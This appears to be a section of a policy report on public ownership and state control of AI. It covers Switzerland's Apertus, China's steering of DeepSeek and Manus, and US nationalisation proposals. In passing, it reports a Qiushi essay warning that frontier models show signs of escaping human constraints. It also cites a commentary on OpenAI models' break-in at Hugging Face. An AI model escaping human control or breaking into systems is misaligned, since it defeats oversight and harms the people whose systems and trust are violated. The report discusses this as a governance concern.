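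The Apertus chatbot also has a weaker search component than the Luna chatbot and receives half as much text from the city's website, so some of its errors are search errors. For example, it could not name the new mayor because the search had not found the right page. Users also asked the two chatbots different questions, but on 25 questions that Liip put to both, 76% of the Apertus answers were good, against 92% for Luna. Luna is far from OpenAI's strongest model, so the gap between Apertus and the frontier must be much larger.

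Liip gave Apertus less text because its tokens cost about four times as much as Luna's. This seriously weakens the yardstick argument. A private company can charge at most the public price plus whatever its extra quality is worth to the customer, so a public model that is both worse and more expensive puts no pressure on the private price. Apertus is free to download, but somebody has to pay for the chips to run it, and a large company can run a small, efficient model very cheaply. Chinese open-weight models probably do much more to hold down prices.

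Apertus has had more success as a standard for openness. It shows that a developer can train a large model while respecting opt-outs and documenting the data. Developers can still argue that doing so lowers the model's quality, and Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, who supports open models, told Swissinfo that it does.

### Who uses it

People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but downloads are a poor measure of use. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derived models.

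The canton of Ticino is perhaps the best example of Apertus in use. Artificialy adapted the 8-billion-parameter model to translate the canton's administrative documents, and the migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) also report that journalists at Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, use Apertus to search years of parliamentary transcripts. In September 2026, the Swiss technology company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. According to Anchisi (2026), this gives the researchers direct feedback from everyday use for the first time. Liip, however, has not used Apertus in any client project.

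Version 2.0 of Apertus is due in 2027. The team doesn't plan to catch up with the frontier, and one of its leaders, Imanol Schlag, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Even so, it uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing, which other scientists also want. Researchers apply for time on Alps through open calls, and the initiative allocated 8.5 million GPU hours in its third round.

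### Singapore adapts other developers' models

Singapore began a S$70 million (about $52 million) national programme for language models in December 2023. Its SEA-LION models are for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, which American developers had largely neglected. AI Singapore, the government-funded body that makes them, trained the first versions from scratch, then switched to adapting existing models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. One recent version builds on Apertus, which Teo says AI Singapore chose because it needed to know exactly what data the model had been trained on.

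Adapting a model costs far less than training one, and the adapted model starts close to the best open-weight models in quality. But AI Singapore can't inspect the training data of Llama, Gemma or Qwen, and it depends on foreign companies continuing to publish weights, though they can't take back the models it already has. For a small country that mainly wants good answers in its own languages, adapting seems the better choice. Switzerland's approach of training its own model makes more sense if the aim is also to train researchers and know what is in the data, and Singapore can use the Swiss model for free.

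### Public computing

Governments also offer compute to researchers who could not otherwise afford it. In the four programmes below, announced capacity is much larger than the capacity running in early 2026.

| Programme | Budget | Running by early 2026 | Announced | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), United States | Pilot without a large budget of its own; a federal task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years | Time on existing public machines and donated company services | A permanent operations centre, for up to $35 million | The National Science Foundation and partner agencies, which review applications |
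| Genesis Mission, United States | $320 million in first investments | The Energy Department's existing supercomputers | New machines, including one with 100,000 Nvidia chips | The Energy Department |
| AI gigafactories, European Union | €20 billion fund, to attract private money | None; smaller public "AI factories" operate | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Private operators for most capacity; public bodies for the share they pay for |
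| Empire AI, New York State | More than $500 million, public and private | A first machine in Buffalo with roughly a hundred Nvidia H100 chips at its opening | Much larger machines at the same site | A consortium of universities and research institutes, for their own researchers |

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, began the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in January 2024. By late 2025 it had supported about 600 projects. Nvidia and Microsoft together contributed services worth about $50 million. Because of such donations, Sitaraman and Pascal do not consider the programme truly public. A researcher studying the weaknesses of a company's products may need computing credits from that company.

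President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train models and run automated experiments. The order itself provided no money. The largest new machine, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is a joint project with Nvidia and Oracle. Its 100,000 chips would provide very roughly the computing power of 240,000 H100 chips, about a fifth of what Anthropic was using in December 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the 24 organisations that signed up as partners, so the laboratories will also use private models on public problems.

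The EU's plan is the largest of the four. If the gigafactories used the same generation of chips as Solstice, five of them would supply about as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The €20 billion fund equals roughly seven months of Anthropic's recent spending on compute. Private investors are supposed to add much more, and they will expect a return, so most of the capacity will probably go to paying customers. Researchers and start-ups get better terms at the existing AI factories, where many can get free computing time after applying to the EU's supercomputing body or the host country.

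New York's programme is tiny by comparison, but its first machine was working within a year of the governor's announcement. California has moved more slowly. SB 53, its law on frontier models, also set up a group to plan a public cloud called CalCompute and report by January 2027.

### Accountability, pay and dependence on suppliers

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for a public option for AI since 2023. They want models that anyone can use, built under political oversight, so that the public has a say in decisions such as which data to use and how a model should behave. Sitaraman and Pascal add that Congress, courts and journalists can examine a public agency more easily than a company. They also expect a government with its own models and engineers to negotiate better with suppliers, because it can judge their claims and do the work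 itself if the price is too high.

Public ownership doesn't guarantee this kind of accountability. Apertus is open to inspection because its team published almost everything, not because Swiss voters control it. A government could build a secret model, or one that flatters the people in power. The Trump administration already uses purchasing rules to influence how private models handle political topics, and it could influence a model of its own without a contract. Sitaraman and Pascal accept that public AI needs strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

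Glenn Lockwood's objections in *A critique of the call for public AI* are mostly practical. Lockwood, who has worked on supercomputers for government and industry, considers staffing the biggest obstacle. Leading AI engineers would have to earn more than the US president's $400,000 salary, and many would still dislike the slow pace and bureaucracy. Lockwood also doubts that government computing centres are reliable enough, and would like to see one of the world's ten largest public supercomputers finish training a model with a trillion weights.

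The Swiss project Apertus shows that a public body can train a respectable model, but it leaves most of Lockwood's doubts about a frontier model unresolved. About a hundred people, many of them students and university researchers, completed a large training run on Alps, which ranked among the world's top ten supercomputers. They had to fix crashes, faulty drivers and slow storage, with help from the manufacturers. The prospect of publishing their work probably attracted people whom a ministry could not have hired. But Apertus was well behind the frontier when it came out, and a model with a trillion weights would be fourteen times larger.

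Lockwood is also right that a public body can't avoid depending on private suppliers. The American company HPE built Alps, which runs on Nvidia chips made by TSMC. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips Switzerland could buy, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before it took effect. A supplier or a foreign government can withhold the next generation of chips, though it can't easily take back those already installed.

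Sitaraman and Pascal warned in 2024 that a contractor might withhold a critical service over a political disagreement. Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever done this. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is only a partial example, because the company refused new terms but did not cut off the service. The US government interrupted access far more in 2026, when it ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and later issued its export order on Fable. A model owned by the US government would not protect a federal agency from the president's orders, but a Swiss hospital with a downloaded copy of Apertus could have kept using it whatever the US government or Anthropic did.

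### What a weaker model can do

For many public tasks, a model two years behind the frontier is good enough. An office can use it to translate letters, search archives or summarise documents while keeping the papers on its own computers. The office can also test one version thoroughly and keep it for years without a supplier changing it. Ordinary open-weight models offer these advantages too, and often give better answers. A fully open model is most useful where the training data matters, as in medicine or research on bias and memorisation. EPFL researchers have used Apertus as one basis for MeditronFO, a fully open system for building clinical models.

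A weaker model is a poor substitute when work requires the most capable ones. Artificialy still finds Apertus behind other open-weight models at tasks with many steps, such as comparing and booking flights. A government that relied on Apertus for cyber defence would be at a serious disadvantage against attackers with stronger models. Safety researchers also couldn't study it to learn what the most capable private models might do. They need access to those models, or a public budget hundreds of times larger than Switzerland's, perhaps for a single state-run frontier project.

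## State direction of private AI companies in China

China leaves most model development to companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). None of them is a state-owned enterprise, but the state influences what they release, which chips they use and who may buy the companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, calls this "state steering".

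### Registration before release

Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required companies to register most chatbots before offering them to the public in mainland China. The developer assesses its own model and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials can test the model themselves before the national office decides.

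A 2024 technical standard specifies what developers have to test. It lists 31 risks, most of which concern the content of a model's answers, such as subversion, discrimination and stolen trade secrets. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions are about Chinese politics and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

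Baidu's Ernie Bot was among the first services to pass. Baidu had limited it to invited users since March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services.

The measures also require that answers uphold "core socialist values" and that training data come from lawful sources, with consent where the law on personal information requires it. Under the 2024 standard, developers should reject any data source with more than 5% illegal or harmful material. Because of the content rules, DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

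### Special shares and party organisations

The Chinese state sometimes buys about 1% of a company's subsidiary and receives a board seat with it. China's 2017 rules on internet news provide for these "special management shares". In April 2021, a company owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance makes TikTok and the Doubao AI models. It has said it needed the arrangement to get Chinese news licences and that the stake does not affect its business abroad. Nobody has reported such a share in DeepSeek or Moonshot.

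The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and Chinese company law obliges firms to support that organisation's activities. In 2018, after regulators closed one of ByteDance's apps for vulgar content, the company's founder publicly apologised and promised to strengthen the party's work there. But a party branch in a private firm has less formal power than one in a state-owned enterprise, where the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does.

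### Subsidies, purchasing, travel and exports

| Instrument | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute subsidies | City policies | In July 2025 Shanghai offered companies 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers for computing |
| State purchasing | Instructions to projects that receive state money | In 2025 officials told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, Reuters reported |
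| Limits on travel | The 2012 law on exit and entry, and informal advice | In early 2025 officials advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal |
| Limits on sales abroad | Rules on technology exports, with a list of restricted technologies | In August 2020 the Commerce Ministry added recommendation algorithms to the list, so ByteDance would have needed its permission to sell TikTok with its algorithm |

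Officials often rely on unpublished advice and instructions. A company can't easily challenge these in court, and outsiders usually learn of them from anonymous sources.

### DeepSeek and the state

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a project of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng had co-founded. High-Flyer already owned about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, bought before the United States restricted their sale. It paid for DeepSeek from its own profits, so DeepSeek didn't need state money or outside investors.

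The state became much more interested in DeepSeek in January 2025, when the company published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that competed with the best American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of the release and one with President Xi Jinping in February. Local governments adopted the model within weeks. They did not need a contract with DeepSeek because the weights were free.

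The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In August the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei chips. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. The officials' advice seems to have delayed DeepSeek by several months, but the company was able to abandon it.

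In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round. It raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of over $50 billion, according to Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that founder Liang Wenfeng led the round himself, which helped him keep control of the company.

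According to Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang held, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. Only the national AI fund was exempt. It invested 1 billion yuan, which would have bought about 0.3% of the company at that valuation. Ordinary votes on a stake of that size would give the fund very little influence, and no special veto has become public.

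A second round in October raised 105.5 billion yuan. State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, supplied about 28 billion yuan (about 27%), up from about 1 billion (2%) in the first round. Across both rounds the state supplied about 19% of the money, but it owns a much smaller share of DeepSeek because Liang and the other earlier owners kept most of their shares. It is not publicly known whether the new state investors have votes.

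DeepSeek doubled the size of the second round while it was still raising the money, partly because chips had become expensive. The price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose in four months from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, over five times the price in most countries. US export controls help to cause this scarcity, which probably gives the state more influence than its shares do. SMIC, the state-owned chip manufacturer, is one of the new investors, and the two telecoms companies run large data centres. Like Anthropic, DeepSeek may come to depend on shareholders that also supply its computing power.

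### The Manus acquisition

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. At first it ran on other companies' models, including Claude. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025, the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in the company, which then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the move let the company avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms.

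Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion, and Chinese authorities began investigating almost at once. Under rules in force since 2021, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, and the Commerce Ministry can review investments that give foreigners control of important technology companies. Their decision is final, and they can make the parties undo a deal that has already closed. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review.

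In April the NDRC ordered Meta to give up Manus. Meta insisted that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it obeyed the order. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete any data they had generated since the acquisition (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

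The Chinese state could therefore stop an American company from keeping a business that was legally Singaporean. It had power over the founders personally and leverage over Meta, which earned about $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024. But the order could not erase whatever Meta's engineers had learned in the meantime. It may also lead ambitious founders to leave China earlier, before they have anything officials want to keep.

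Manus's founders again run it as an independent company, and the state did not take it over. However, China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes the company's ownership as unresolved and mentions talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

### How open weights weaken the state's control

*从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026) presents open weights as a Chinese strength. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all publish their models' weights, and their models cost a fraction as much as comparable American ones. This wins users abroad and makes it harder for the US government to decide who may have a capable model.

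Once a Chinese developer releases a model's weights, both the developer and the state lose control over how the model is used. The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company in Paris can run DeepSeek's model without registering it. The model still keeps some of its political training when it is used abroad. In September 2025 the American testing body CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. But the American company Perplexity had already published a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered questions about Tiananmen.

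The state keeps more control inside China. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion weights and, like Kimi K3, is too large for most users to run themselves. A Chinese host that offers it to the public has to register.

In the summer of 2026, some Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) adds that the talks also covered unreleased models. Including these models matters because export limits come too late for weights that have already been published.

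Xi then called for China to "encourage open source and openness" in a speech on 17 July. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warns against reading this as a final decision, since Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro in August, so the talks had not ended open releases by then.

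### New laws and the warning in Qiushi

China still has no general AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised faster work on a comprehensive one. Wang also announced laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards for a system's whole life cycle. Such standards could apply to training and internal use, which the registration of public services mostly does not cover. But Wang gave no date, and the cabinet dropped a draft AI law from its legislative plan in 2025 after listing it in 2023 and 2024.

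Two weeks later, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay on global AI governance. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that humans did not intend and even threaten human survival. The essay recommends laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

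jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs also notes that some may read it as the journal's own view, and that it does not call for slowing down. The warning was not a slip, since Qiushi's website repeated it on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). It also fits a commentary from July, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), which used the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face to argue that loss of control is a real risk.

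So far the concern has had little visible effect on Chinese companies. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The Qiushi essay is mainly about international cooperation and proposes no limit on what Chinese developers may train. It warns that criminals use open-source tools to mass-produce false content, but it also calls for countries to share safety tools as open source.

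### Nationalised in all but name?

The Cairo Review notes that American analysts often describe Chinese developers as already nationalised in all but name. The law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng made a more general argument of this kind in *Beyond Ownership* (2015). They found that successful Chinese firms, whether state-owned or private, depend on the state for subsidies and market access and carry out its policies, so knowing who owns a firm says little about who controls it. The registration rules, the passports and the Manus order all fit this description.

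In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, and that it appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and related organisations. The Cairo Review, by contrast, says there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry. The procurement records are weak evidence of willing help, because anyone, including the armed forces, can download DeepSeek's weights. The official's other allegations may rest on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

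Some argue instead that the state needs these companies to stay independent. According to The Cairo Review, a takeover could drive away the best researchers and slow development, so officials build computing platforms, standards and purchasing programmes around the companies instead. Angela Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese technology regulation, has likewise argued that China enforces its AI rules more leniently than their wording suggests, because the state also invests in AI companies and buys from them.

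The history of the 2023 measures supports Zhang. An April draft would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After companies and scholars objected, the final version required companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted models that they do not offer to the Chinese public.

DeepSeek is hard to describe as nationalised. Liang sold more than 150 billion yuan of shares, made most of the first investors give up their voting rights, went back to American chips, and kept publishing weights while officials debated whether to stop that. A state-owned enterprise could not have done all of this. China's developers also compete fiercely on price, which a single owner would have little reason to allow.

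But the companies' independence has weak legal protection. In November 2020 regulators stopped the $37 billion share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder Jack Ma criticised them in a speech. Anthropic sued the US government over its blacklisting and won in one of two courts, whereas China's Manus decision allowed no appeal. The state's restraint seems real, but officials can reverse the policy.

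The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would take tougher measures if an indispensable developer resisted guidance, a model caused a serious incident, or war broke out over Taiwan. Even then, according to the Review, Beijing would start with tighter licences, compulsory government access and control over computing power, and would leave the company's name and formal ownership unchanged.

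## Full public ownership and single national or international projects

China's government steers its AI companies without owning them. Some Americans want the US government to own the most capable models outright, either by taking over existing companies or by moving all frontier development into one public project. Others want several countries to own such a project together.

### Four proposals

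Nationalisation, the transfer of a company or its assets to the state, is the most familiar of these ideas. For example, the US government could take over OpenAI and Anthropic and leave Google and Meta as private competitors.

A single national project would end that competition. Supporters often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and a congressional commission on China called for a similar project in 2024. The government might not need to buy any companies to create one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that it could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though it is doubtful that this would work.

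In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Allies would join partly to get advanced chips. Belfield assumes that training costs will keep rising until only the richest companies and states can pay them, and accepts that the plan makes much less sense if better algorithms reduce the need for computing. Better algorithms have partly reduced that need. Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations possible by 2030, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26.

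CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is another possible model for an international AI project. Its member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. CERN's founding convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. An AI laboratory that copied the publication rule would have to publish its models' weights, so criminals and hostile governments could use them too. Without the rule, its members would have to agree on who could hold a copy of the weights, and each additional copy would increase the risk of theft.

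Most of these proposals leave some questions of control open. The table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Proposal | Owner of the weights | Who approves training | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalised companies | The national government | A public agency that answers to the legislature | The public, through services that need not make a profit |
| One national project | The national government | The project's leaders, or a board with legal authority over them | Whoever the government allows to use the models |
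| Allied partnership | Probably the partnership | Member governments, with the companies involved | Members, which also get access to chips |
| Laboratory like CERN | The laboratory | A council of member states | All members, or everyone if the laboratory publishes its weights |

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI, also considers a model based on Intelsat, which several governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. A member's share of the votes depended on its investment, and the United States started with about 61%. The US government would find this system more acceptable than one vote per country, but its partners would have little power to stop a training run.

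Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government if AI then improved itself very quickly. Membership could matter a great deal, because countries outside the project would have no vote in that government. This is speculative, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes its papers as closer to work in progress than to finished research.

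### Soft nationalisation

Many analysts expect the US government to gain increasing control over private frontier AI developers through contracts, rules and orders, without buying the companies. They call this soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review predicts that it will happen in stages. The government would first demand reports and tests to learn what developers are building, then require its permission for some training runs and releases. Later, it would move selected models into secure facilities and claim priority for chips and power. It would take over a company only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

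Parts of each stage already exist. Developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access, the Commerce Department has forced one company to withdraw two models, and the Pentagon runs Claude on its own networks. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" as a possible response to superintelligent AI.

The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington further:

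- a model becomes extremely capable at hacking, biology or independent research
- officials learn about a major training run too late
- the armed forces come to depend on a private model
- China makes a breakthrough, or pairs frontier models with its military in a threatening way

Soft nationalisation is much cheaper than ownership. At their spring 2026 valuations, buying OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $1.8 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the US federal government spends in a year. Google DeepMind would be hard to separate from Google's other businesses. The government already gets much of what it wants from these companies without buying their shares or managing their staff.

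A company under soft nationalisation still makes any decisions that government contracts or orders don't cover. Its managers choose which experiments to run, how carefully to monitor them and whether to delay a profitable model for another week of tests. Owning the company would give the government control over these decisions too.

### Confiscation, rescue or neither

The most radical recent proposal is in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), a column by the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman. After readers mistook the plan for a bailout, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. Ackerman sees nationalization as a question of sovereignty, because a few very rich people control a technology that could kill large numbers of people and eliminate many office jobs.

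Ackerman points out that the public cannot tell whether AI companies are building something deadly or exaggerating the danger to raise their share prices. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, recently put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. If he is even roughly right, it is very hard to justify letting a private company decide whether to continue developing AI.

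The legal part of the plan is much weaker. Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act, which no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution would require compensation anyway. It is also odd to object that AI companies are becoming part of the security state and then propose to give the state everything they have. A public owner could classify the work, and outsiders might know even less about it than they do now.

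*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes waiting for the companies to fail, then turning their research side into national laboratories and running their data centres like public water or electricity utilities. The new agencies would take no advertising, use properly licensed training data and stop several companies from spending money on nearly identical training runs.

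Waiting for the companies to fail would largely solve the problem of compensation, because shares in a collapsing company are cheap. But both companies filed for stock market listings in June 2026 and were still preparing to sell shares that autumn, so investors had not yet rejected them. If investors did reject them and the government took over, it would also inherit their bills. Anthropic's computing alone costs about a fifth as much each year as all federal research and development, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion.

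Schneier and Sanders also partly undermine their own argument when they write that models lose their value within months and that free open-weight models are only a few months behind. If so, the government could download a free model almost as good as Anthropic's. The more valuable asset is the staff, whom the government cannot force to stay. Schneier and Sanders would put them on civil service pay and let anyone who objected leave. Some would stay because they believe in the mission, but in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Google and Meta would still be hiring.

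In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues against public ownership. He contends that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that a government owner would have to choose in advance which companies and methods to support. He also worries about free speech, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation for dealing with AI's risks.

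The argument about discovery is strong for ordinary products. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all began as small organisations that a national planner might well have overlooked. The concern about speech is reasonable too, since the Trump administration already uses purchasing rules to influence how chatbots answer political questions. But customers mainly reward quality they can see. Competition does much less to prevent harm to people who never bought the product, and Thierer's alternative depends on regulators being able to detect that harm.

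### An economic test of ownership

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents a simple model of when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private company to do so. In the model, no contract can cover everything, so whoever owns the prison, hospital or data centre decides whatever the contract leaves open. The paper treats regulation as another kind of incomplete contract.

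A manager runs the service and can make two kinds of effort. Effort *e* saves costs of c(e) but does hidden harm of b(e) to quality. Effort *i* improves quality by β(i), after any extra costs. Each unit of effort costs one unit of money. The gain to society is therefore:

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

The best result for society requires c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1, where the prime marks the gain or harm from a little more effort.

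A private owner keeps all the savings and bears none of the hidden harm, so the owner cuts costs until c′(e) = 1. To earn anything from better quality, the owner has to negotiate a higher price with the government. The model assumes that they split the gain equally, so the owner improves quality only until β′(i)/2 = 1. Private owners therefore cut costs too much and improve quality too little.

A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, and the government takes the hidden harm into account. But the government can replace the manager and still use most of the manager's ideas, losing only a share λ of their value. The manager can bargain only over this share and gets half of it. The conditions become (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 and (λ/2)β′ = 1, so public managers make too little of both kinds of change.

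Suppose that c = 4√e, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5. The hidden harm is either 3√e, which is 75% of the savings, or √e, which is 25%. (The paper assumes that harm rises at least in proportion to effort. The square roots break this assumption, but they keep the arithmetic simple and do not change the reasoning.)

| | Private, high harm | Public, high harm | Private, low harm | Public, low harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
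| Effort to cut costs, e | 4.00 | 0.02 | 4.00 | 0.14 |
| Costs saved, c | 8.00 | 0.50 | 8.00 | 1.50 |
| Hidden harm, b | 6.00 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| Effort to improve quality, i | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Quality added, β | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Net gain to society | 1.00 | 1.86 | 5.00 | 2.73 |

The private owner behaves the same way whether the hidden harm is low or high, because someone else bears it. When the harm is low, society benefits from an energetic owner who cuts costs and improves the product. With these numbers, public ownership under a fairly unambitious manager becomes the better choice once the harm exceeds about 63% of the savings.

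The case for public ownership depends on harm that contracts and regulators cannot catch. If inspectors could measure that harm and fine the owner for it, the owner would cause less of it, and private ownership would be the better choice. This is why Hart and colleagues favour private weapons manufacturers. A cheaper missile may be worse, but the military can test whether it meets the specification. Hart and colleagues think governments should run foreign policy themselves, because nobody can write down in advance what diplomats will have to do.

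Frontier AI currently looks more like foreign policy than like missiles. A developer can save money by testing for a week less, guarding its weights poorly or running a risky experiment without enough supervision, and auditors cannot yet reliably measure the resulting danger. Better tests would weaken the case for nationalisation. The possible harm is also unusually large, so Hart and colleagues' assumption that the damage from cutting corners never exceeds the savings may be false for AI. If the damage, b, were 5√e, a private owner would produce a net loss of 3.00, while a public manager would cut no corners and produce a gain of 1.75.

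The result also depends on how easily the government can replace its managers. If a public laboratory depended on a few irreplaceable researchers, λ would be 1, and public ownership would yield 3.19 with high harm and 4.69 with low harm. It would then almost match private ownership even in the case that most favours private ownership. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* objects that the original model simply assumes public managers are easier to replace. It instead attributes their weak incentives to soft budgets, meaning that governments tend to cover public managers' losses.

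The model leaves out several things that matter for AI, including racing, because it has only one provider. A careful developer may lose customers or staff to a faster one, which increases the reward for cutting corners. Public ownership would not necessarily remove this pressure, because a state project might be racing another country. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that competition, profit and speed all conflict with safety, and propose treating AI as a commons. A public project meant to beat China would avoid the profit motive but would still face competition and pressure to move fast.

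The model also assumes that the government can see the harm but cannot prove it in court. Governments often know much less about what happens inside an AI company. A public owner would have the right to inspect, but its managers could hide bad news from ministers just as a private company's managers can.

The paper's basic model assumes that the government wants what is best for society. The paper relaxes this assumption in two ways. Corrupt politicians tend to privatise too much, because a buyer will pay a larger bribe than a job applicant. Politicians who want to reward supporters with jobs keep too much in public hands. But the paper does not analyse the possibility that a government uses the service against its own citizens, which may be the most serious objection to a state monopoly on advanced AI.

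### Public and private ownership in other industries

In ordinary industries, private companies usually perform better than state-owned ones. *From State to Market* (Megginson and Netter, 2001) reviewed studies of privatisation around the world and found that most companies became more efficient and profitable after governments sold them. Hart and colleagues cite similar evidence for rubbish collection, where residents quickly notice bad service.

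The warning about hidden harm fits prisons better. When Hart and colleagues wrote, private prisons in the United States cost about 10% less than public ones, mainly because they paid guards less. Over fifteen months in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51, though the prisons may have counted injuries differently. In 2016, the US Justice Department's inspector general also found more safety and security incidents per prisoner in private federal prisons than in comparable public ones in most categories examined.

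Private ownership can also improve essential services. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) studied Argentina in the 1990s, when about 30% of municipalities privatised their water supply. Child mortality fell by about 8% in those areas, and the effect was largest in the poorest ones. The government had run the old water companies badly, and the new owners invested in pipes and treatment.

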